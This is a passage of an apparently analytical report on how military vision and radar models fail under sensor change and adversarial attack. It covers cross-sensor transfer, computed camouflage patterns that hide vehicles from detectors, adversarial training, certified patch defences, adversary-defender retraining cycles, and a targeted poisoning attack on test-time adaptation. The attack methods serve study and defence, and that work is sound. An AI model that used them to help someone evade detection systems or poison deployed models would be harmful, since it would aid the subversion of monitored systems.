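If a model scores 90% on its old sensor and 50% on the new one, a remedy that raises the new score to 70% recovers half of the loss. By this measure, physics-based simulation has done well on MSTAR. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux started with an ordinary network that scored 23.5%, and by 2025 the score with combined simulators was 87.9%. This closes about 85% of the gap to 99%, though much of the gain came from better training methods and a larger network. Modelling rough ground, tested with everything else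 unchanged, closed about 40% of the remaining gap.

Calibration alone recovers only part of the lost accuracy. It adjusts brightness so that the same ground gives the same values on both sensors, or in simulated and real images. In the 2022 experiments by Camus and colleagues, a network trained with a badly chosen background level scored 25.5%, while one trained with a level close to MSTAR's scored 43.1%, recovering about a quarter of the loss. Randomly varying the background and other conditions gave 50.5% and didn't require knowing the right level. Calibration takes little effort and is worth doing, but it can't restore details that the new sensor doesn't record.

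Pretraining on radar images from many sources reduces the drop in score when the band or polarisation changes, but not when the angle or scene does. When the band changed, HiViT lost 16 points and SARATR-X, which has radar pretraining, lost 7, a reduction of a little over half. The reduction for polarisation was about 40%. When the angle or scene changed, SARATR-X lost at least as many points as HiViT, although it still scored higher. ConvNeXt lost only 8 points when the band changed, without radar pretraining, so a better network design can apparently help about as much with a change of band as pretraining on 180,000 radar images.

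Developers can also adapt a detector with unlabelled images from the new sensor. Qin and colleagues trained theirs on labelled images from the old satellite and unlabelled ones from the new satellite. They trained a second network to identify which satellite an image came from using the detector's features, and trained the detector to produce features that made this difficult. The method also matched objects with similar arrangements of bright points, to avoid, for example, making an aircraft's features more like a building's. On Gaofen-3, mAP rose from 14.5 to 56.3 and recall from 17% to 66%.

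There is no score for a detector trained on labelled Gaofen-3 images, so the exact share of the loss that the method recovered is unknown. It is at least 49%, the share if such a detector scored a perfect 100. But Qin and colleagues chose some of the method's settings by how well it scored on the new images, which requires labels that a user in this position would not have. Without those labels, the gain might be smaller.

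A small labelled sample from the new radar produced the largest gains in transfer between two real radars. Yang and colleagues adapted their FARAD-X detector to MiniSAR using one to ten labelled images and tested it on 70 others. Their method uses one set of features that both radars share and several sets that can differ between them. The table compares this with continuing to train most of the network on the new images. Both rows give mAP at 50% overlap.

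| Labelled images from the new radar | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued training | 22.5 | 19.4 | 30.4 | 36.8 | 41.0 | 47.7 |
| Shared and separate features | 22.5 | 47.2 | 51.2 | 69.0 | 76.1 | 73.6 |

By the same reasoning as for Gaofen-3, one image recovered at least 32% of the loss and five recovered at least 60%. A similar collection averages about 11 vehicles per image, so five images may contain 50 or more labelled examples. That is still a modest amount of work for an army with access to the new radar and some vehicles to image. *Cross-Sensor SAR Data Generation Using Diffusion Models and Feature Migration* (2026) proposes getting more from such a sample by using real images from a new satellite to make an image generator imitate their texture and noise.

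The choice of method mattered as much as the number of images. With one labelled image, continued training made the detector slightly worse. Yang and colleagues also found that a mistake in an earlier method's published code had switched off the step that aligns the two radars' features. Correcting the mistake raised that method's score with one image from 29.1 to 43.4, which was more than the further gain from their own design.

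Even with the better method, one labelled image is not always enough. When Yang and colleagues trained on MiniSAR, which has only 80 training images, and moved to a third radar, FARAD-Ka, one labelled image raised the score only from 22.6 to 23.9. Their tests, like the usual camouflage benchmarks, also left out every scene without a target, so they provide little evidence about false alarms over empty ground.

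## How well do patterns optimised against a model work in the physical world?

In simulation, a computed paint scheme can hide a car almost completely from a detector. In a 2026 trial on a full-size car, the best pattern reduced the models' detections by about half. Unlike a net or branches, such an adversarial pattern can leave the vehicle plainly visible to people. Training a model on adversarial patterns restores much of its accuracy, at least against similar patterns. Mathematical guarantees of robustness exist only for small patches, not for a repainted vehicle.

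### One pattern for many views

Anyone with a copy of a detector can calculate the gradient, which is how much a small change to each pixel would raise or lower a vehicle's score. Repeatedly making small changes to lower the score will usually produce an image in which the detector misses the vehicle.

In the field, an adversary controls the vehicle's surface but not the camera, so one pattern has to work from many angles and distances and in different light. The usual approach is to look for the pattern with the lowest average score:

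p* = arg minₚ E[ s(f(A(x, p, t))) ]

Here x is a scene, t is a set of viewing conditions, and A(x, p, t) is the resulting image of a vehicle with pattern p. The detector is f, s is the score it gives the vehicle, and E is the average over scenes and conditions. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, use an objective of this form, with an extra term that keeps the pattern smooth. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, call the approach expectation over transformation.

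Suppose a vehicle in ordinary paint scores 0.9 in each of ten views. One pattern lowers the score to 0.1 in a single view and does nothing in the other nine, for an average of 0.82. Another lowers it to 0.4 in all ten. At a reporting threshold of 0.5, the first pattern hides the vehicle in one view and the second hides it in all ten, even though the first produced the lowest single score.

The average covers only the conditions that the adversary included. A pattern computed for clean paint in simulated sunshine may fail on a muddy vehicle in the rain, just as a model trained on summer photographs may fail in other seasons.

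### Results in simulation

In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) computed a pattern for an Audi E-Tron in a driving simulator, using YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, as the target. A change to the pattern that lowers the detector's score from one side of the car may raise it from another, and their method reduces this problem. Averaged over all horizontal directions and over camera elevations from 0 to 60 degrees, YOLOv3's average precision at 50% overlap fell from 90.2 with normal paint to 2.2 with the pattern. The table gives the scores by distance.

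| Paint | 5 m | 7.5 m | 10 m | 12.5 m | 15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60.4 | 90.5 | 90.2 | 86.3 | 84.3 |
| Computed pattern | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Weather made little difference to how well the pattern worked. Across the conditions tested, the car in normal paint scored between 79.0 in fog and 94.0 in rain, while the patterned car's highest score was 5.3, in bright noon light. The pattern was weakest at ground level, where the patterned car scored 12.5. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the tyres, which the pattern doesn't cover and which help the detector find the car.

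The study also tested older patterns in the same way. The best one from 2022 left YOLOv3 with a score of 52.6, one from 2023 left it with 32.2, and one from 2024 left it with 13.2. Attacks have improved quickly, at least in simulation. But the team computed and tested its pattern in the same simulator, which resembles testing a model on a random split of its own data. Fifteen metres is also very short for a military sensor.

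### Scale models and full-size objects

For their real-world trial, Liang and colleagues printed the pattern on 1:24 scale models, about 20 centimetres long. They show the results only in a plot. The pattern worked less well than in simulation and was again weakest from low angles.

Other recent trials also used scale models. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) put a pattern on a 1:18 model car and reports success rates of 66% to 73% against three families of detectors. The rates were higher in simulation, mainly because the simulated scenes didn't match the real ones. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) placed an 18-centimetre printed car in front of projected photographs. It had too few test images to calculate a reliable average precision. In the aerial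 scenes, the detector's confidence stayed below 0.55 for one version of the pattern and below 0.22 for another. A system with a threshold of 0.5 might still have reported the car in some images with the first version.

A full-size trial is better evidence because it includes real sunlight, curved bodywork and printing errors. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) covered a full-size Audi with a printed pattern. They took 150 samples from different directions and distances, using a six-camera rig like those on self-driving cars. They did the same for the car in normal paint and with an older adversarial pattern.

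The success rate was the share of detections in normal paint that the model lost when the car carried the pattern. Against the model used to compute the new pattern, it was 49.6%, compared with 30.0% for the older pattern. A detection counted only if its box overlapped the true one by at least half, so the model may have detected some of the "lost" cars but put the box in the wrong place. The trial also did not include a car with an ordinary bold design, which would have shown how much of the effect any unusual paint job might produce.

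Clothing has produced stronger results. In *AdvTiles* (2026), people wearing a computed pattern evaded a person detector more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles. Ordinary camouflage clothing had almost no effect in the same test, which suggests that the computed pattern, rather than camouflage colours in general, caused the evasion.

### How fragile are the effects?

Alexander Schwegmann, the Fraunhofer camouflage researcher quoted earlier, told Saab that adversarial effects are at present "sometimes quite fragile in the real world" because they depend on geometry, sensor type, distance and other factors. He expects adversarial patterns to become more important, but as an addition to conventional camouflage, which Saab sells and so has a commercial interest in.

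In physical trials, Zheng and colleagues photographed people with 30 types of printed patch under different lighting. Detection scores rose from about 60 to 85 as the camera moved back to 9 metres, so the patches lost much of their effect at that distance. Brighter light also weakened them. Distance matters partly because it lowers the resolution at which the camera captures the pattern. If a vehicle 7 metres long spans only 30 pixels, each pixel covers about 23 centimetres, and any finer detail blurs into an average colour.

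However, distance weakens the detector as well as the pattern. In the scale-model trial by Liang and colleagues, detection scores fell as the camera moved away, probably because the detector had more difficulty with a car that appeared smaller, whatever its paint. A pattern that loses some of its effect at long range might still hide a vehicle that the detector would barely find without it.

A printed pattern that changes only a vehicle's visible colours has little effect on a thermal image. Schwegmann notes that most research on adversarial patterns has concerned visible light, although he sees potential in other bands.

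A pattern that works less well in the physical world than in simulation can still do serious harm. Losing half of all detections would matter to any army, but how much depends on whether the misses cluster. If misses were independent between images, a model that missed a car half the time would detect it at least once in five images about 97% of the time. But a drone on a straight approach sees the car from nearly the same direction throughout, so if the pattern works from that direction, the model could miss the car in every frame. Lyu and colleagues give success rates over all their samples, which don't show how often this would happen.

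The trials described here also leave out the military case of a dirty tank seen from a drone hundreds of metres away. Their results show that the effect can survive printing and daylight at close range, but are weak evidence about longer range.

### Transfer to a model the adversary has not seen

An adversary seldom has a copy of the enemy's model, but can compute a pattern against a substitute model instead. Such a pattern often transfers, meaning it also works on the real target, because models trained on similar images tend to rely on similar features.

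Liang and colleagues tested a pattern optimised against YOLOv3 on five other detectors in simulation. In normal paint, the car's score on these detectors was between 90 and 98. With the pattern, it fell to 6.3 on DETR, 14.6 on Faster R-CNN, 22.7 on YOLOX and about 28 on the other two. The pattern was less effective on unfamiliar models but still removed most of the score. All six detectors were trained on the public COCO photographs, which probably made transfer easier. A military model trained on secret images from a different sensor may share fewer features with any model the adversary can download.

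In the full-size trial, the pattern's average success rate was 51.2% over three unseen models, slightly higher than on the model that Lyu and colleagues had attacked directly. But all four models combine their camera images into the same kind of overhead map, and the team had aimed the pattern at that map, so a detector that works directly on single images might be harder to fool. The results also varied between similar models, from 42% to 64% for two versions of a model called BEVDet, so an adversary who can't test a pattern on the actual target can't rely on the average.

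It is less clear whether a pattern transfers between vehicles. Lyu and colleagues say that a pattern is tied to one vehicle's shape and must be recomputed for a different class of vehicle. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* reports that a pattern made for an SUV remained effective on a sports car and a minibus. The two studies used different methods, so the SUV pattern may depend less on shape.

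A defender can also weaken transfer by changing the model constantly. The AdROD system of Wu and colleagues generates a new group of slightly different detectors for each video frame and combines their detections. An adversary can know how the system works but not which detectors will process the next frame. On a small onboard computer, a group of ten detectors processed 5.4 frames a second, compared with 66.9 for a single detector. A faster version runs one detector and uses the group only when a tracked object suddenly disappears. That suits a stop sign the car has already detected, but it would not help with a vehicle the single detector had missed from the start.

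### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds attacks to the training data and updates them as the model learns. The developer looks for model weights θ that keep the error low even after an adversary has made the worst change allowed:

θ* = arg min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ B} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner part finds the change δ, within a permitted set B, that most increases the model's error L on image x with true label y. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Training alternates between the two. The choice of B is critical because the model learns to resist only the changes in B and similar ones.

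In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a person detector on strong changes in small patches and, at the same time, faint changes over the whole image. They then tested it against a patch and two patterns that cover a person's clothing, AdvTexture and AdvCaT. The table gives average precision at 50% overlap. The clean and patch columns use the same set of photographs, and the clothing tests use computer-generated people.

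| Training | Clean images | Patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faint changes only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Faint changes and patches | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

The gain came with a loss of less than one point on clean images. Li and colleagues also computed the attacks against each defended model, which is a harder test than reusing old patterns. The detector's training included no clothing patterns, so some of the protection carried over to a new type of attack. Training on patches alone did not have this effect and gave scores of only 1.6 and 0.8 on the clothing patterns.

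The protection was uneven across designs. With the same method, the detector DN-DETR scored 56.8 against AdvCaT but only 16.8 against AdvTexture, while FCOS scored only 26.0 against AdvCaT but 55.1 against AdvTexture. A developer who tested only one pattern could have badly misjudged either model. Nearly all the tests were digital. Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are sufficient because attacks usually get weaker when printed, and add that their detector found people in most frames of four real videos.

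Lyu and colleagues tried adversarial training on vehicles. After further training on 500 simulated images of their patterned car, the main model's score on that car rose from 0.191 to 0.615, almost equal to the 0.618 it scored on the car in normal paint. A smaller model's score rose from 0.285 to only 0.479, compared with 0.721 in normal paint. They tested both models on the pattern used in training, so the recovery is little evidence of how either would handle a new one. An army that captured a patterned vehicle could probably restore much of its model's accuracy on that pattern, but the adversary could then print another.

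Training defences on more varied patches can help them handle new patterns, but not reliably. Zheng and colleagues used a collection of 94 patch types to retrain defences that find patches and remove them from the image. On a design missing from the collection, retraining raised the score with one defence from 4 to 71, but with another only from 18 to 22.

### What a patch certificate guarantees

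The results of adversarial training apply only to the attacks that somebody tried. A certified defence provides a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the model's answer on a given image. For patches, the limits usually let the adversary change one square area, up to a known maximum size, anywhere in the image and in any way, but nothing outside it.

In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) explain the leading method, PatchCleanser, which covers parts of the image with blank squares called masks. They use 36 masks, arranged so that at least one completely covers the patch wherever it is. A clean test image is certified only if the classifier names the sign correctly under every mask and every pair of masks, 666 combinations in all.

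Suppose an adversary adds a patch to a certified image. One of the masks hides the patch completely, so the image under that mask is identical to the clean image under the same mask. The classifier therefore gives the right answer there, whichever second mask is added. It may give a wrong answer under a mask that leaves the patch visible, but that answer will change when the second mask hides the patch. The defence accepts an answer that differs from the majority only if that answer stays the same under all the second masks, so the defence always returns the correct label.

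The proof is sound, but many images don't meet its conditions. With ordinary training, Saxena and colleagues could certify at most 4.8% of traffic-sign images against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. A mask over the centre of a speed-limit sign hid the number, so signs for 30, 50 and 80 looked the same. Training with masks raised the certified share to 60.0%. Accuracy on clean images was 93.7% with the defence, compared with 99.2% for an ordinary network without it. A military classifier could have a similar problem if a mask covers the turret that distinguishes one tank from another.

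The loss in clean accuracy can be smaller on everyday photographs. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares several defences on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the paper's figures for PatchCleanser with its best network, which scored 84.8% without a defence.

| Share of the image that the patch covers | 1% | 2% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on clean images | 84.1% | 83.9% | 83.8% |
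| Correct and certified | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |

For a 3% patch, the defence is guaranteed to give the right answer on 59% of the test images. On the other 41%, an attack might succeed or fail. Like other test scores, these percentages may not hold in the field.

Another difficulty in the field is that nobody knows whether an image already contains a patch. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove that earlier masking methods can never certify an image in which a patch has already fooled the classifier, even if they could certify the clean version. This is because masking the patch changes the classifier's answer, and the certificate requires the answer to stay the same. Their method, which uses up to four masks at once, recovered and certified the right label for 35.1% of successfully attacked ImageNet images when the patch covered 0.5% of the image, and for 24.8% when it covered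 2%. Certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds each, which is too slow for live video.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, work on certificates that a harmful patch will trigger a warning, but not that the system can recover the right label. This weaker guarantee may be enough for some uses, such as when an operator can send suspicious images to an analyst.

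Most of these results are for classifiers, which don't have to locate the object. Zheng and colleagues tested two certified defences for detectors, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, on images with a single patch. Detectors with these defences scored between 68 and 72, compared with 86 to 87 for the best defences without a proof. An attack tailored to an uncertified defence may lower its score, as the later section on red-teaming discusses. Certified defences are safe from tailored attacks only while their assumptions hold. ObjectSeeker's guarantee assumes one patch per image, and *DisPatch* (2025) found that ObjectSeeker performed significantly worse when there were several.

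Other researchers try to prove properties of the network without masks. Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, verified 91% of their samples, compared with at most 70% for earlier methods. But the samples were images of single digits, and the proof assumes a limit on how strongly the adversary can change each area.

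### Why a certificate does not cover a repainted vehicle

A masking certificate works because the masks can hide everything the adversary changed and still leave enough of the object to recognise. When the pattern covers the whole vehicle, a mask large enough to hide the pattern hides the vehicle too. The classifier could then pass the test only by identifying the vehicle from its background, which is the shortcut Shaya found in radar models. Such a certificate would guarantee nothing once the vehicle moved to different ground.

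Fewer images can be certified as the patch grows. In the comparison by Lyu, Lin and colleagues, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet dropped to almost zero when the patch reached 130 pixels across in an image 224 pixels wide, about a third of the area. Adding more patches has a similar effect. Zhou and colleagues report that two earlier methods could not certify any images against two patches that each covered about 5% of the image.

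Even a single panel on a vehicle can take up too much of the image for a certificate to cover as a drone approaches. A panel that fills 1% of the image at 100 metres fills about 4% at 50 metres and 16% at 25, so a certificate for patches of up to 3% would no longer apply by 50 metres. Nets, branches and new paint also fall outside the guarantee because they change more of the image than the proof allows.

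## What happens when the adversary and the model keep adapting to each other?

In late May 2026, photographs appeared online of Russian army trucks with bold white stripes over their usual dark green. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) identified Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks and noted that the paint covered most of the outside, including the wheels and tyres. Ukraine had been increasing its drone attacks on supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, partly with the Hornet munitions mentioned earlier.

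The photographs show only that somebody painted the trucks, and experts inferred the purpose. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that a model should perform worse on a pattern missing from its training images. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin agreed that the paint might work better than many people expect. Stripes also make a truck easier for people to see, as Newdick points out, so they make sense mainly where the painters expect software to search for the trucks.

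Nobody has published detection rates for striped and plain trucks, and the paint may not do much. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 report, quotes a Russian military blogger who thought the stripes unlikely to affect modern algorithms, and Branka Marijan, a Canadian researcher, who says that paint offers little protection from a thermal camera. A person also approves each strike, as described earlier. But the paint could still work before that stage, because a Hornet operator reportedly selects a target that software may already have flagged, and might never look at a truck that the software missed.

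RFE/RL describes a swirling black-and-white design as newer than the stripes and a possible sign that the patterns are evolving. The evidence for this is weak, because Newdick's article of 1 June already shows both designs. They appeared within days of each other at most, and two units may have painted their trucks differently. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, did say that Russian forces were "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine was adapting too, but declined to give specifics.

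An earlier case is similarly uncertain. In 2023, Russia began covering the wings of bombers at its Engels air base with car tyres. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) took a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as confirmation that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles. Moore had said many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. He was giving a general example, and offered no detection rate or evidence of Russia's intentions. Cotovio and Mezzofiore, in *Russia is covering aircraft with car tires*, could not verify the purpose, and experts told them the tyres might also give some physical protection against drones.

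Moore's more useful point was that if it takes six months to retrain a model to recognise aircraft with tyres on their wings, and the enemy puts something else on the wings the next day, the retraining achieves almost nothing.

### What a retraining delay costs

Suppose an adversary introduces a new disguise every T days, and the defender needs t days to retrain the model. Until the update arrives, the model misses a share m₁ of the vehicles. Afterwards it misses a smaller share, m₀. If t is less than T, each cycle has t bad days and T − t good ones, so the mean miss rate is

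[t m₁ + (T − t) m₀] / T = m₀ + (m₁ − m₀) t/T

With made-up values of 10% for m₀ and 50% for m₁, the model misses about 23% of vehicles on average if the adversary introduces a new disguise every 30 days and retraining takes 10 days. The table shows the average for other disguise intervals and retraining times.

| New disguise every | Retraining takes 3 days | 10 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
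| 90 days | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| 30 days | 14% | 23% | 50% |
| 10 days | 22% | 50% | 50% |

In the cells with 50%, each update arrives after the adversary has dropped the disguise it was meant for. In Moore's example, where the adversary repaints every month, cutting the retraining time from six months to three would make no difference, but cutting it from 30 days to 10 would more than halve the miss rate.

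Retraining time includes much more than computation. Somebody has to notice the new disguise, collect and label images of it, train and check the model, and load it onto the drones. Noticing may be the slowest step, because when the model misses a truck, there is no report to investigate. Humphreys expects retraining to require thousands of images of painted vehicles, but it might take fewer, since Lyu and colleagues needed only 500 simulated images to restore one model's score on their patterned car.

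The formula makes three simplifying assumptions, and relaxing them could change the result substantially. It counts every day equally, but an adversary who knows that a fresh disguise works best will send more trucks in the first days. If 60% of the trucks travel in the first 10 days of the 30-day cycle, the miss rate over all journeys is 34% instead of 23%. The formula also assumes that the whole fleet changes disguise overnight and that every disguise works equally well. In practice, troops would repaint gradually and probably keep the designs that seemed to save trucks.

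Retraining may also push the miss rate below its old level. Newdick suggests that a drone could learn to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. The formula leaves out the false alarms that could follow. Marijan warns that a model trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle, and Russian military trucks share their roads with civilian traffic.

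Finally, the formula treats T as fixed, but a real adversary might repaint when trucks start getting hit again, so the timing of each new disguise would depend on the defender's last update. Suppose the adversary repaints 20 days after each update. Cutting the retraining time from 10 days to 5 then shortens the whole cycle from 30 days to 25. The mean miss rate falls to 18%, compared with 17% if the adversary had kept to the 30-day schedule, which is a small difference with these numbers.

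### Deploying a model changes the data it meets

Researchers study this kind of response as strategic classification, in which people spend money or effort changing their features to get a better result from a deployed decision rule. A truck crew, for example, will repaint if it expects the protection to be worth the paint and labour. A model is therefore safer relying on features that are hard to change, such as a truck's length or engine heat, even if colour gives a better score on the test set.

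Performative prediction is a broader theory that covers any effect of a deployed model on its data, whether or not anyone intends it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a traffic service that forecasts a quiet road. Drivers switch to that road, and the forecast becomes wrong. In the theory, θ stands for the model's weights and D(θ) for the distribution of data after that model is in use. The error that matters is then

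PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

where Risk is the model's average error on a distribution. Ordinary training holds the distribution fixed and looks for the best θ. Here, changing θ changes the distribution as well.

"The best model" can therefore mean two things. A model is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that result from deploying it. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is judged after the adversary has responded to that model.

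Retraining only on the latest images can leave a model missing far more targets than training on every known disguise. In a hypothetical example, a developer can train a model on green trucks, striped trucks, or both. A model trained on one style misses 10% of the trucks in that style and 50% of the others, while a model trained on both misses 15% of either kind. The adversary always paints the whole fleet in whichever style the current model misses more. If the developer keeps retraining on the latest images, the adversary keeps switching styles, and every new model soon misses 50% of the trucks. The mixed model would hold the miss rate at 15%, but the developer would never choose it based on the latest images, because a model trained only on the current style misses just 10% of them. The developer could avoid this problem by keeping old disguises in the training data and testing each model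 on all of them, until the adversary introduced a third style.

Repeated retraining can converge to a single stable model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a theorem by Perdomo and colleagues that guarantees this only when three conditions all hold. The error must curve upwards at a rate of at least γ as the weights move away from their best values (strong convexity). Its gradient must change by at most β for each unit of change in the data. The data must shift by at most ε for each unit of change in the weights, with ε smaller than γ/β. Each round of retraining then multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, five rounds leave at most about 3% of the original distance.

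These conditions are a poor fit for a recognition model used in war. The error of a deep neural network is not strongly convex in its weights. A small update to the model can also lead an adversary to repaint a whole fleet, and the limit on ε rules out such a large response to a small change. The basic theory also assumes that an adversary always responds to the same model in the same way, but a real adversary remembers what worked last time. Some extensions of the theory relax this assumption.

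Even where the theorem applies, it does not guarantee a low miss rate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected around such a model never contradict it, even though a better model may exist. Finding the optimal model is harder still, because images collected while one model is in use generally do not show how the adversary would respond to another. A developer comparing two candidates before deployment therefore lacks the data needed to choose between them.

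The adversary's response can also help the defender. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call it steering when a model lowers its error by shifting the data to a more favourable distribution. If recognition models have led Russian troops to use paint that people can spot easily, an army with enough human observers may have gained from the change, even if its models now miss more trucks.

### Time-ordered tests of malware detectors

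Armed forces do not publish monthly scores for models whose targets keep changing, but researchers have measured something comparable in malware detection. Malware detection models classify apps as harmful or harmless, and malware developers rewrite their code to evade them. Researchers in the field call distribution shift over time "concept drift."

The usual random split hides this drift. Suppose an army has 1,000 photographs of trucks, and the last 100, all from June, show striped trucks. A random split with 80% for training puts about 80 of those photographs in the training set and 20 in the test set, so the test measures how well the model recognises a disguise it has already seen. Training on the photographs up to the end of May and testing on those from June measures how well the model would have recognised striped trucks when they first appeared. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity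 in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that the two splits "answer different questions", and that only the time-ordered one tests the model as deployment does, on data collected after its training data.

*DRMD* (2025) lists three rules for such tests, taken from earlier work on malware. All training samples must come before the test samples, all test samples must come from the same time window, and the share of malware in the test set must match its real-world share. Breaking these rules can inflate the scores.

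The decay can be severe. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They trained four standard models on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year for testing. They then tested the models on later years without retraining them. The table gives the results for LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless apps that the model flagged.

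| Test data | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back months of 2013 and 2014 | under 2% | 2.7% |
| 2016–17 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–25 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The false-alarm rate fell while the miss rate soared, much as one landmine detector's precision rose in the United States while its recall collapsed.

Scores on *LAMDA* dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat from 2019 to 2022, and dropped again in 2024. The decline was different on an older collection of Android apps, where the same type of model missed 22% of malware one year after its training data, 48% after two years, and 45% on average over the next four years. *LAMDA* contains a far higher share of malware than a typical phone would encounter, so precision in real use would be lower than in the test.

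Performance sometimes declines much less. *AsmRAG* (2026) divided a test set covering June 2023 to December 2024 into four successive periods. One standard detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.948 in the first period to 0.905 in the last. The score of another detector, which compares new code with stored examples that work similarly, fell only from 0.968 to 0.951. Features tied to what a program does apparently stayed useful longer than those tied to how its file looks.

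*AndroTruth* (2025) compared random and chronological splits for classifying malware by family. Both of its models did substantially worse on the chronological split, where they trained on earlier years and were tested on later ones, even though the later samples all came from families seen in training. Part of the drop may come from having less training data. One model's average F1 across families was 43% when training stopped at 2020 and 62% when it stopped at 2022.

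The malware figures may overstate how quickly a vehicle detector would decay. Malware authors can often test their code against real detectors before releasing it, and changing code takes them little effort, whereas a repainted truck keeps its size, wheels and hot engine. Some of the malware decay also had nothing to do with evasion, because Android and ordinary programming habits changed over the years. But the figures could also understate the speed of decay, because a fleet at war can change its paint within weeks, while the software drifted over a decade. The figures are good evidence that a random split can miss a large loss, but they don't reliably indicate how large the loss would be for trucks.

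An army could measure it for its own models. If the battlefield frames at Ukraine's Avengers Labs carry dates, its developers could train on all the frames from before a given month, test on that month's, and repeat this through the war. The drop in performance from month to month would also give real values for m₀ and m₁.

### Updating a model on unlabelled field data

Much of the retraining delay comes from collecting and labelling images. Test-time adaptation avoids this step by adjusting the model's weights during use, on the unlabelled images that arrive. One common method adjusts the weights to make the model's predictions more confident. Another treats the model's predictions as labels and trains on them. Either could reduce t in the formula above from days to almost nothing.

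Adapting a model by rewarding confident predictions can recover much of the accuracy lost to a new camera or bad weather, when most of its answers are still right. It is riskier when most are wrong. Suppose a model gives a truck painted with stripes a 30% probability of being a vehicle and 70% of being background. Rewarding confidence on that image alone would push the model towards being surer that it shows background, deepening the error caused by the paint.

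An adversary can also exploit the updates. *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) studied a shared service that updates its model on batches of images from several users, one of whom is hostile. The attacker had a copy of the original model but did not know the updating method and could not see the other users' images. By submitting altered images, the attacker made the updated model give a chosen wrong label to images with a particular marker. This worked about 90% of the time.

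The model's other answers stayed close to normal. Earlier attacks had pushed whole classes of images towards one label, and an operator might notice the sudden surge in that label. The statistics that an operator can check without the correct labels looked much the same with this attack as without it, and the defences Nguyen and Nguyen tried did not reliably stop it.

The experiments used standard benchmark photographs and a classifier, and the attacker altered image files directly. An army's enemy would usually have to use physical objects in front of the camera, where computed patterns tend to lose some of their effect. A drone that adapts only to its own video also gives an attacker less opportunity than a service that pools images from many sources. Still, a system that learns from whatever it sees in a contested environment learns partly from scenes the enemy has arranged.

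Having people check a sample of images before each update would make such an attack harder, but it would also delay the update. In the earlier example, five extra days of checking would raise the mean miss rate from 23% to 30%. Without the check, nobody would have tested the model in its current form before it went into use, a problem that the rules on retesting after an update are meant to address.

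## How low a failure rate can a finite test demonstrate?

If a model detects 299 vehicles out of 299, the result shows with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of such vehicles. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% with the same confidence requires detecting 2,995 out of 2,995. Both figures assume that the trials are independent and that vehicles in the field resemble those in the test. Many frames of the same vehicle provide far less evidence than the same number of different vehicles. If an adversary can choose the worst condition, the required number rises into the thousands, and if that condition is missing from the test, the results can leave no useful upper limit on the miss rate.

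### Tests without a failure

Take a trial to be one real vehicle shown to a model whose weights and threshold stay fixed, and a failure to be a miss. If the model misses each vehicle with probability p and the trials are independent, it detects all n vehicles with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A perfect score is therefore evidence against high values of p. The usual standard rules out every p that would give a perfect score less than 5% of the time, so the upper limit is the p that solves

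(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a model detects all n vehicles in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large. Showing a miss rate below 1% at this confidence level takes 299 vehicles, because a model that misses 1% of vehicles has a 5.004% chance of detecting 298 in a row and a 4.95% chance of detecting 299.

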